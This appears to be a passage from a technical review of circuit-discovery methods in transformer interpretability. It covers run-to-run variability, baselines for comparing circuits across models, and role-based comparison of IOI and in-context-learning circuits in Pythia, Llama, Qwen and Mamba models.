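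On examples that both models solved, the average IoU was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, without changing the circuits or the scores, the IoU fell to about 0.028, equivalent to sharing about half a head out of ten.

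Suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place in both models. A program that selects ten heads and breaks ties by head number picks the same ten both times, so the IoU is 1. If it picks ten of the tied heads at random for each model, the lists share one head on average, and the IoU is about 0.05. The tied scores don't show which of the 100 heads matter most, so the perfect agreement comes from the numbering.

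A significance test does not detect this problem. Sheng and Fu compared the overlap of 0.666 with random draws from the 31 heads that appeared in any of the top-ten lists. The draws averaged 0.199 (p < 0.001), so the overlap was too high for chance, but its main cause was the tie-breaking rule. The same rule gave an IoU of 0.95 between 90% sparse models trained from different random seeds, although there is no reason to expect their head numbers to match. Ties are probably responsible there too, though Sheng and Fu reported results with random tie-breaking only for the dense and 75% sparse pair.

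Sheng and Fu then ranked heads in another way that produced no ties at the cutoff. They adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights and added up the scores for each head. Across nine tasks, the average IoU between the dense and 75% sparse models was 0.00585, almost the same as the 0.00534 expected by chance. Sharing one head on one task and none on the other eight gives this average. This doesn't show that the models use different mechanisms, because they came from separate training runs and could score this low even with the same mechanism.

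Sheng and Fu also compared the circuits without using head numbers. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer, by the types of component they join, and by whether those components also appear in circuits for simpler proofs. The IoU between the top ten groups in the dense and 75% sparse models was 0.163. When they drew groups at random with equal probability, the average IoU was 0.126 (p = 0.04). When they made higher-scoring groups more likely to be drawn, the average rose to 0.155 and the p-value to 0.32. The apparent agreement therefore came mostly from groups that score highly in each model separately.

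A dense model and a 50% sparse model overlapped more than expected under the score-weighted baseline, at 0.326 compared with 0.186. Broad categories can therefore reveal some similarity between separately trained models, but they also increase chance overlap. In an extreme case, two extractions from the same 75% sparse model had an IoU of about 0.8, while random sets from the same candidates averaged 0.75 to 0.77.

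## How much circuits differ between runs on one model

Two searches for the same task on one model can return different circuits, and searches for unrelated tasks can return similar ones. A comparison between two models therefore rests on two premises:

1. A difference between the models' circuits is evidence of different mechanisms only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs on one model.
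2. A similarity between the models' circuits is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is larger than the similarity between circuits for unrelated tasks.

The model's mechanism doesn't change between runs, so any difference between the circuits comes from the search or the sample of prompts. These can also explain a difference of the same size between two models. Circuits for unrelated tasks often share parts that the model needs for nearly every task, so two models' circuits could be just as similar without sharing anything specific to the task being studied.

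The gap between the two baselines determines how well a similarity measure can distinguish a shared mechanism from unrelated ones. Suppose repeated runs on one model score 0.7 and circuits for unrelated tasks score 0.4. A score of 0.68 between two models would then suggest a shared mechanism, and a score of 0.42 would not. If repeated runs scored only 0.45, hardly any score could separate the two cases.

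### Repeated runs in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their study of 75 ACDC circuits to test whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. In their copying task, each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target word. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the second copy of the five. The copying rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could change the words without changing the task.

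The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. For a control condition, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. All the words were lowercase, and each band had the same mix of word lengths. They made three draws for each of the five conditions, sampling new words and prompts each time. They ran ACDC on every draw in five models, using one threshold per model. The table gives the average edge IoU between pairs of circuits.

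| Model | Same band, different draws | Different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The gap is statistically reliable in every model, but it is tiny compared with the variation between draws. In Pythia-1.4B, an IoU of 0.385 means that two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. Nearly all of the difference between bands also appears when the search is repeated within one band. Without those repeats, a researcher who ran ACDC once per band would find an IoU of about 0.37 and could easily conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

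Two other results looked like specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges. In Pythia-1.4B, they kept 3.2% of the graph for the lowest band and 2.5% for the highest. Circuits also transferred unequally. In the same model, circuits from the two lower bands were 92.1% accurate on words from the two higher bands, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. The difference in size probably explains the unequal transfer, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

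### Whether the differences affect the computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differing edges did anything specific to a band. They started from the universal core, the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In Pythia-70M, 81% carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

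The researchers describe the added edges as unique to one condition, but the set may have included every edge outside the universal core, since in all five models the gain on the edges' own band matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. Either way, the edges in one band's circuit but not in the core helped every band almost equally.

The universal core is too strict to serve as the circuit. It kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70M. The researchers left the 70M model out of this second comparison because its own accuracy on the task was only 30% to 67%, which made the estimate unstable.

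Circuits from different draws of the same band were also interchangeable. A circuit's accuracy on test prompts from another draw was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on prompts from its own draw, even though only 21% to 27% of the circuit edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three draws.

Another test did not use circuits. The researchers ran the intact model on a prompt from one band, replaced its residual stream at the final position with the stream from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the models above 70M parameters, and the success rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is limited evidence of a shared computation because the best layer was late in every model, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream probably already contains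 the answer. The test shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it could have reached that answer in different ways.

### A test with two known mechanisms

Finding no difference in function is informative only if the method can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table.

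Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. These six models therefore used different parts for the two rules, and the researchers knew this before they searched for circuits.

The same search and transfer tests then clearly separated the rules. Repeated runs for one rule had an average IoU of 0.789, and their circuits transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. These rules were easy to tell apart, though, because one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The result doesn't show that the tests would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their heads.

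### Limits of the null result

The copying experiments can't rule out small differences between the bands. They had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remaining advantage to patching from corrupted prompts, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models almost unable to do the task with any of the circuits, so there was little room for an advantage. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models grew to 5 to 7 points but was not statistically significant. The results therefore give no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms, but they don't exclude slight specialisation.

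The circuits are also too coarse to show some differences between bands. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and the transfer test would not detect it. The circuits also would not show different features inside the same head. The researchers did find one real effect of word frequency, which was that the model reached its final answer later for rare words (at 78% to 90% of its depth) than for common ones (61% to 72%). They could not explain the delay, but it was the same in the circuits as in the intact models.

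A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, gave similar results. In Pythia-410M, circuits for different bands even overlapped more than circuits from repeated runs on the same band (IoU 0.69 versus 0.63). Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that circuit size caused the unequal transfer on the copying task. Both studies used only Pythia models, so the variation between repeated runs in other model families is still unmeasured.

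### Keeping an edge or keeping all of its source's edges

Whether these differences are visible depends on how the researcher tests a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps clean values only on the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps clean values on all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one of them is selected. "Source" here means the node an edge leaves, not the source model.

The second test can restore far more edges than the search selected. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges. If a circuit contained one edge from each of ten such heads, source-level evaluation would keep 4,090 edges, or about an eighth of the graph.

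Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the universal core had accuracies of 12% to 62% in edge-level evaluation and 51% to 99% in source-level evaluation. The gap between the two evaluations was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. The core is an incomplete circuit. The full circuits in the models above 70M already kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in edge-level evaluation, so their scores could rise much less.

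Source-level evaluation is especially unsuitable for testing whether two models connect similar heads in similar ways. It gives the same score to any two circuits with the same source nodes, even if the selected edges connect those nodes differently. It may also favour the model with more layers, because an early head in that model has more outgoing edges to restore. Edge-level evaluation avoids both problems and needs no extra forward passes.

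### Changing the prompts

The Pythia experiments varied the words but not the sentence structure. Rai and colleagues used prompt variants that also differed in structure or difficulty. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, they reported average IoUs of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for the same task. These values are similar to those for repeated draws in the larger Pythia models, but the differences between Rai and colleagues' circuits often did affect performance.

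In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on IOI prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 73% on those prompts but 42% on prompts with three. Replacing the names with labels such as "Person X" lowered faithfulness by 13 to 23 percentage points across three models. The largest drop was 79 points, in Qwen2.5-7B, on the task of recalling which object is in a box. Most of these failures probably occurred in only one direction, since only seven of the 136 pairs in the paper's later version failed to transfer in both directions.

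Two circuits with an IoU of about 0.4 can therefore be interchangeable or can fail on each other's prompts. For the same reason, the repeat baseline has to use the same kind of prompts as the comparison between models. If the researcher rewrote the prompts for the target model's tokenizer, for example, they should run the source model on both versions.

A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues first found separate circuits for addition and for recalling the contents of boxes in Llama-3.1-8B. The top 5% of edges for the two tasks had an IoU of 0.26, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 5.8% on addition. When they replaced a tenth of the box prompts with addition problems and repeated the search, faithfulness on addition rose to 87.1%. When they used equal numbers of both, a single circuit of the same size had a faithfulness of 89.8% on addition and 85.1% on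 boxes.

The same could happen within one task if a model uses one mechanism for some prompts and another for the rest. Two models' circuits might then look alike because each contains both mechanisms, even if the models apply them to different prompts.

### Sampling noise and multiple correct answers

New prompts can change a circuit even when they come from the same template. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's score as an estimate of its average effect over all the prompts that could represent the task. Using exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small, they found that an edge's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. The instability therefore does not come only from gradient approximations, although EAP and its variants added to it.

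Choosing a circuit makes the problem worse, because an edge is either in or out. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.012 and 0.010, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts. If the errors are independent, a sample of 100 prompts ranks the edges in the wrong order about 39% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to about 19%. If the cutoff lies between the two edges, swapping their order changes the circuit, although the model would behave almost identically with either edge.

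Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each one. They also changed the prompt wording, the type of patching, the attribution method and the way of averaging scores. They concluded that nearly every source of variation produced highly unstable circuits. When they varied several settings together for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, no method consistently gave a tight group of similar circuits.

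More prompts reduce sampling noise, but they don't help if several circuits are equally correct. In the two-edge example from the section on ACDC, {a} and {b} are both fully faithful however many prompts the researcher uses. This is non-identifiability: the evidence is not enough to single out one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by Méloux, that checked every possible circuit in small networks trained on Boolean functions. The study found many circuits with no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and more valid explanations as the networks grew.

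Chen and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 by training a mask over the edges, much as Subnetwork Probing trains one over components. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They tested the circuits with zero ablation.

On IOI, the search returned two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They shared only 96 edges (an IoU of 0.041), about twice the 46 or so that two random circuits of these sizes would share. As the researchers found more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with just three edges, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three.

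Because the search was designed to avoid overlap, these results show how different two successful circuits can be, but not how much ordinary reruns differ. The two circuits also may not be independent routes to the answer in the intact model. Removing the first circuit's edges and leaving everything else in place lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit may have needed the 96 edges it shared with the first, or other parts of the model may have interfered with it. A search that trains a mask might also find combinations of edges that give the right answer in isolation but play little part in the model's usual computation.

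In a comparison between models, the baseline from repeat runs should therefore come from the same search method as the comparison. If 0.041 were the baseline for two ordinary ACDC runs, almost any difference between them could be attributed to the variation expected from repeat runs. A baseline from ACDC runs that differ only in visit order would leave out the variation that comes from new prompts.

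### Circuits for unrelated tasks

The other baseline is the similarity between circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani studied addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 1,000 prompts per task to find circuits and 200 more to test them.

As noted earlier, their EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average IoU of 0.56 between different tasks. The average for RelP circuits was lower, at about 0.38, but still higher than the IoU of 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. This baseline should therefore also use one attribution method throughout.

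A circuit that overlaps heavily with other tasks' circuits may still help explain its own task, because the few parts that differ could be the important ones. Li and Subramani tested this with the specificity gap. For each task, they measured how much accuracy dropped when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracted the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 60 points and ablating the other circuits reduced it by 50 on average, the gap would be 10 points.

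The average gap was only 0.7 points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. Ablating the circuits usually did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type, and for EAP-IG the difference averaged 56% of the model's accuracy. But ablating the circuits did about as much damage on other tasks.

Part of this result is unsurprising in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits contain most of them, so ablating any of the circuits removes much of the model. Too few blocks also remain outside the circuit to build a random control with the same mix of components. But the Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads than MLP blocks, and their average specificity gaps were also small, from -0.6 to 2.7 points.

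Subtracting the common components doesn't isolate the mechanism for a task, either. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in a task's circuits for every prompt, then compared each pair of tasks to separate the shared components from those exclusive to one task. Ablating the shared components caused the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually damaged the other task as much. The exception was again addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

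### Smaller units are more specific but less consistent

Li and Subramani got the opposite result when they repeated the tests on individual neurons in the MLP blocks, using 229,376 to 350,208 neurons per model. The average specificity gap rose to 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

But the neurons varied greatly between prompts for the same task. Under EAP-IG, the neurons that appeared for at least half the prompts covered a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent between prompts, but they look alike even for unrelated tasks. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, except for IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

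Using learned features instead of neurons did not remove this trade-off. The researchers repeated the tests in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the model's activations as a larger set of variables, only a few of which are active at once. The average specificity gap from ablating feature circuits was 28.3% of the original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. Recurring features covered an average of 17.3% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons. The researchers tested features in only this one model, and no model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, so the trade-off could be different in larger models.

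### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the search in both models on new draws of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three draws, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Finding each of their circuits for the copying task took nearly ten GPU-hours on average, so five draws on each of two models would take about 100 GPU-hours.

Repeats take much less computation with EAP-IG, because it averages scores across prompts. A researcher who saves every prompt's scores can run a bootstrap just by averaging them again in different combinations. For GPT-2 small, the scores for 1,000 prompts take up about 130 megabytes at four bytes each. This doesn't work for ACDC, because each removal depends on the earlier ones. A bootstrap can't show the effect of names or wordings missing from the original prompts, so drawing some new prompts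 is still worthwhile.

The repeated runs can then be combined into a consensus circuit, which contains every component or edge that appears in at least a chosen fraction of the runs' circuits. Li and Subramani combine circuits for individual prompts in this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues combine draws and recommend keeping edges that appear in at least two of three. In their experiments, this kind of voting raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

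A threshold can produce an unfaithful consensus circuit when a model has redundant parts. Suppose half the runs return {a} and the other half return {b}, as ACDC can in the two-edge example. A threshold of 60% discards both edges and leaves an empty circuit, even though {a} and {b} are each faithful. The universal core's low accuracy in Pythia-1.4B may be a milder case of this problem. A consensus circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test. Both models should also use the same threshold, because it affects circuit size. Li and Subramani found that raising P from 50% to 100% made EAP-IG circuits 2.6 to 3.4 times smaller for most of the sizes they tried.

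If a model uses more than one mechanism for a task, grouping the prompts before searching for circuits may help. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which edges received high scores, then searched for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated different tasks cleanly and also separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Grouping requires scores for every prompt and a separate search for each group, so it is best suited to cases where transfer tests have already failed.

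Random controls take little compute because they need only an evaluation, not a new search. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100 of its random sets. But such a control is easy to beat. Beating it shows that the search found something useful to the model, but not that it is specific to the task.

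A control from another task is a stricter test, but it requires one more set of prompts and one more search per model. For example, a researcher comparing IOI circuits in two models can also find an addition circuit in the target model and compare it with the source model's IOI circuit, using the same measure. If the two IOI circuits are no more alike than that pair, the comparison gives no evidence of similarity specific to IOI. Several control tasks are better than one, since overlap varies from pair to pair. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the two sets of science questions had very similar circuits, with IoUs of 0.76 to 0.96 for heads and MLP blocks under EAP-IG, so either would be a poor control for the other.

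## Comparing circuits by the roles of their components

Head numbers don't correspond between two separately trained models, but a researcher can still compare what the heads do. A component's role is what it does in the circuit, whatever its position in the model. If head 9.9 in one model and head 14.2 in another both copy a name to the output, they have the same role. A role graph merges all components in a circuit that share a role into one node. It has an edge from one role to another if any component with the first role feeds a component with the second. Two models can have the same role graph even if they have different numbers of layers and heads. Bali and colleagues instead matched individual heads by attention pattern, which shows where heads attend but not what they contribute.

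### The roles in the IOI circuit

Most of the standard roles come from the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main ones are:

| Role | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
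| Induction | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steers name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Copy-suppression | final "to" | names the model already predicts | lowers the score of the name it attends to |

Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which record at each word what the preceding word was.

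Establishing a head's role requires checking what it writes as well as where it attends. To check that name-mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues gave each head a copy score. They took the residual stream at a name, applied the weights that determine what the head writes, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. The three name-mover heads passed more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

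Wang and colleagues found the edges between roles with path patching. This method replaces one head's output with its value from a corrupted prompt and holds the other heads at their clean values, so that the change reaches only a chosen receiver. They then measured how the altered receiver changed the logit difference. Similar swaps can show what information an edge carries. Altering only the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on where "John" first occurred rather than which name it is.

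### A worked comparison

Consider an invented source circuit with six heads and a target circuit with ten. They have no addresses in common, so their node IoU is 0. After testing each head, the researcher assigns these roles:

| Role | Source heads | Share of effect | Target heads | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 2.1 | 15% | none | 0% |
| Induction | 3.4 | 10% | 4.3, 5.1, 5.6 | 25% |
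| S-inhibition | 6.0, 6.5 | 30% | 9.0, 9.8, 10.4 | 30% |
| Name-mover | 8.2, 8.7 | 45% | 13.2, 13.9, 14.5 | 35% |
| Copy-suppression | none | 0% | 14.1 | 10% |

The researcher calculates each role's share by ablating all the heads with that role together, recording the size of the change in logit difference, and dividing it by the sum of these sizes over all roles.

The circuits share three of five distinct roles, so the IoU of their roles is 0.6. The source has four edges between roles: duplicate-token and induction heads both feed S-inhibition heads, which feed name-mover heads, which feed the output. The target has five. It lacks the duplicate-token edge, but its induction heads also feed the name-mover heads directly, and its copy-suppression head feeds the output. The circuits share three of six distinct edges, for an IoU of 0.5. The effect overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two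 shares for each role, which is 10% + 30% + 35%, or 75%.

The three figures differ because the roles found in only one circuit have small effects. Both circuits detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. The main differences are that the target uses only induction heads to detect the repeat and that these heads have a second route to the output.

Merging heads that have the same role can create a cycle that the model does not contain. If an induction head in layer 4 feeds an S-inhibition head in layer 6, which feeds another induction head in layer 8, the role graph has edges in both directions between the two roles. The shares of effect also include some effects twice, because ablating the S-inhibition heads changes what the name-mover heads do. Measuring each step of the circuit separately reduces this double counting.

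### The IOI circuit across the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues made the fullest comparison of this kind. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with at least 80% faithfulness for four tasks, in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints from a training run of 300 billion tokens. They left the 70M model out of their analysis of roles in the IOI circuit. For the 160M model, they tested every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and for the larger models they tested about a third of those checkpoints.

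A head counted towards a role only if it scored above 10% on the test for that role and ablating it lowered the logit difference. Name-mover heads had to pass the copy-score test. For copy-suppression heads, the researchers removed everything a head did except lower the scores of words the model already predicted, then measured how much of the head's effect remained. For S-inhibition heads, removing a head's position signal also had to lower the logit difference, reduce the name-mover heads' attention to the right name and increase their attention to the repeated one. The paper's appendix describes a looser rule for induction and duplicate-token heads, an above-average score on repeated sequences followed by a manual check.

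The 10% threshold is lenient. Wang and colleagues found that their name-mover heads scored above 95%, but reported only that an average head in GPT-2 small scored below 20%. Which heads are selected may therefore depend heavily on the ablation test.

For each step of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues then calculated how much of the effect came from heads with the expected roles:

step ratio = Σ |effect of each head with an expected role| / Σ |effect of each head that could influence the step|

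The first ratio covers direct effects on the output, the second covers effects on the name-mover heads, and the third covers effects on the S-inhibition heads. Suppose four heads influence the name-mover heads, with effects of 0.9, 0.5, -0.3 and 0.3, and the first two are S-inhibition heads. The second ratio is then 1.4/2.0, or 0.7.

The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed fairly level over training even when the heads themselves changed. In Pythia-160M, other heads replaced head 4.6 in copying names. On another task, head 5.9 lost its ability to promote the next item in a sequence just as head 11.0 gained it. Comparing addresses would count these replacements as changes to the circuit, but the role graph stays the same.

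The main difference between the models was that Pythia-160M lacked duplicate-token heads. Circuits also tended to have more nodes in larger models, but this trend is uncertain. With only six Pythia models in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the Greater-Than correlation, at 0.9, does. Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models have more heads in each role rather than more specialised heads, which would increase the node count without changing the role graph.

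This is good evidence that the Pythia models do IOI in broadly the same way. But when the ratio is just above 50%, almost half of a step's effect comes from heads without an expected role, and those heads could work differently in each model. The result also may not extend beyond the Pythia family.

### Other model families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tested the IOI roles in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. The study selected heads by attention pattern, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

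| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | -82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | -17 | -18 |
| S-inhibition | -33 | -32 | +1 |

In each model, removing the heads with a different role hurt performance the most. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads with a name-mover pattern improved performance, although Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads were important throughout the Pythia models.

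The two findings may be compatible. Tigges and colleagues required the heads to copy names and measured their direct effect with other heads held fixed. The cross-family study required only that the heads attend to the right name, and it let later heads respond to the ablation, so backup heads could have compensated. In that study, removing Pythia 1B's name-mover and S-inhibition heads together lowered the average logit difference from 4.00 to -0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

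The choice of metric also explains part of the disagreement between models. OLMoE scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its top prediction was the right name on only 58.6%, because that prediction was often not a name. Removing its S-inhibition heads hardly changed the top prediction but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the role matters in OLMoE too when measured by logit difference. The study's numbers need replication, because it reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found.

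*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found more agreement between families on another task. The models read up to 12 sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label for its category, and then had to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, writer heads store each sentence's category at its label. Reader heads then find the labels whose category matches the new sentence, and copier heads turn the result into a prediction. Brake heads push against the label the model saw most recently.

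Before comparing Qwen with SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao separated the parts that any transformer would need for this task from those that training could have arranged differently. Agreement on the necessary parts is weak evidence of a shared solution, because any transformer that does the task would have them. Gao and Gao counted a link as replicated if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction, the confidence interval excluded zero, and a matched control had no clear effect. Effect sizes did not have to match.

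By this standard, the main roles recurred with different heads, but some connections between them differed, which a list of shared roles would not show. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of 20 reader heads with those from a prompt in which one example sentence had changed category. With rare words as labels, this produced 60% of the full effect of the change in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and 45% in Llama. They then held the inputs to the late layers fixed to see how much of the readers' effect passed through those layers. In Qwen and SmolLM3, just over a third of the effect remained. In Llama the effect did not shrink, so its reader heads seem to act on the output without the late relay that the other two models use.

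Some roles are visible only when researchers test heads as a group. In Llama, none of the later-layer heads that Gao and Gao tested individually changed the margin between the two labels by more than 0.12 nats (units of log-probability). Removing 24 brake heads together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

### Models without attention heads

Role graphs can also describe models without attention heads. Mamba is a language model that reads a prompt one token at a time. Each layer mixes the last few tokens with a short convolution, then uses the result to update a running state. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130M-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training data.

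The researchers studied induction, which is predicting B after a sequence such as A B ... A. In a transformer, a previous-token head records A at the position of B. When A occurs again, an induction head uses that record to find B and copy it. To find Mamba's equivalent, the researchers patched each layer's state just before the second A. Patching layer 17 had by far the largest effect. They then patched the inputs to that layer's state one position at a time and found that the important information entered at the token after B. They also showed that the convolution had brought A and B together at that position.

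The convolution therefore does the job of the previous-token head, and the layer 17 state stores the pair for later retrieval. The main difference is that Mamba stores the pair one token later than a transformer. The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at IOI and could not explain it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the two models use the same induction algorithm, but they acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively. The role graph is also very simple. Almost any solution has to store A with B and look the pair up later, so this is largely the agreement Gao and Gao would expect from the task itself. A longer circuit would be a better test. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used a version of EAP that scores token positions separately to find an IOI circuit in a 370M-parameter Mamba.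 They reverse-engineered only part of it, so there is not yet a full role graph to compare with a transformer's.

### What the tests can miss

The role tests are usually developed on the source model, so they can find familiar components in the target but may miss a new mechanism. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in a brief look at GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads acted directly on the output, as in GPT-2 small, but not all of them attended to the names. *Test, then Route* (2026) ranked the heads in Gemma-3-4B that carry the IOI answer to the last token. The strongest head accounted for only 27% of the effect. Three of the top ten had a copy score of zero, so a search for name-mover heads by copy score would have missed them.

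A researcher can give heads without a role their own node and report how much of the effect they account for. If the expected roles explain 90% of a step in the source model but 55% in the target model, the researcher should not call the two steps the same. Tigges and colleagues' ratios provide this information for each step.

Another test is to keep only the heads that were assigned roles and measure how well the model still performs. In Qwen, Gao and Gao kept 79 heads at the last token and replaced the outputs of the others there. The model retained about 59% of its margin on prompts with rare-word labels, compared with about 14% for a random set of similar size. Adding another 110 heads raised the margin above the intact model's, but a longer list makes it easier to find heads for every role. The test left the earlier tokens intact, so it did not show whether the set of writer heads was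 complete.

MLP blocks are a larger gap because most role tests apply only to attention heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP block after the first without much harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do IOI. Tigges and colleagues describe two of their four tasks, pronouns and subject–verb agreement, as relying mainly on MLP blocks, and they did not analyse the roles in those circuits in a similar way. In Gao and Gao's Qwen experiments, late MLP blocks received about 40% of what the reader heads passed on. A role graph with only heads would omit that route. The researcher can at least include the MLP blocks as one unlabelled node per step, with a measured effect.

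### When one label covers different functions

A head can pass the test for a role and still do something else in the circuit. The usual induction test measures behaviour on repeated random tokens, where an induction head predicts the next token. In IOI, the same heads help locate the first "John". Gao and Gao found a sharper contrast in Llama, where the 16 heads with the highest induction scores keep the reader heads' attention on the first token and away from the labels. Removing these 16 heads raised the margin by about one nat. Reporting the effect of components without a role label would not reveal this, because these heads have one.

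Copy-suppression heads pose a similar problem, because the label correctly describes their behaviour but not its effect on the task. These heads hurt IOI performance in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names already have high scores by the time the heads act in Pythia, and the heads lower the score of the name that is repeated more often.

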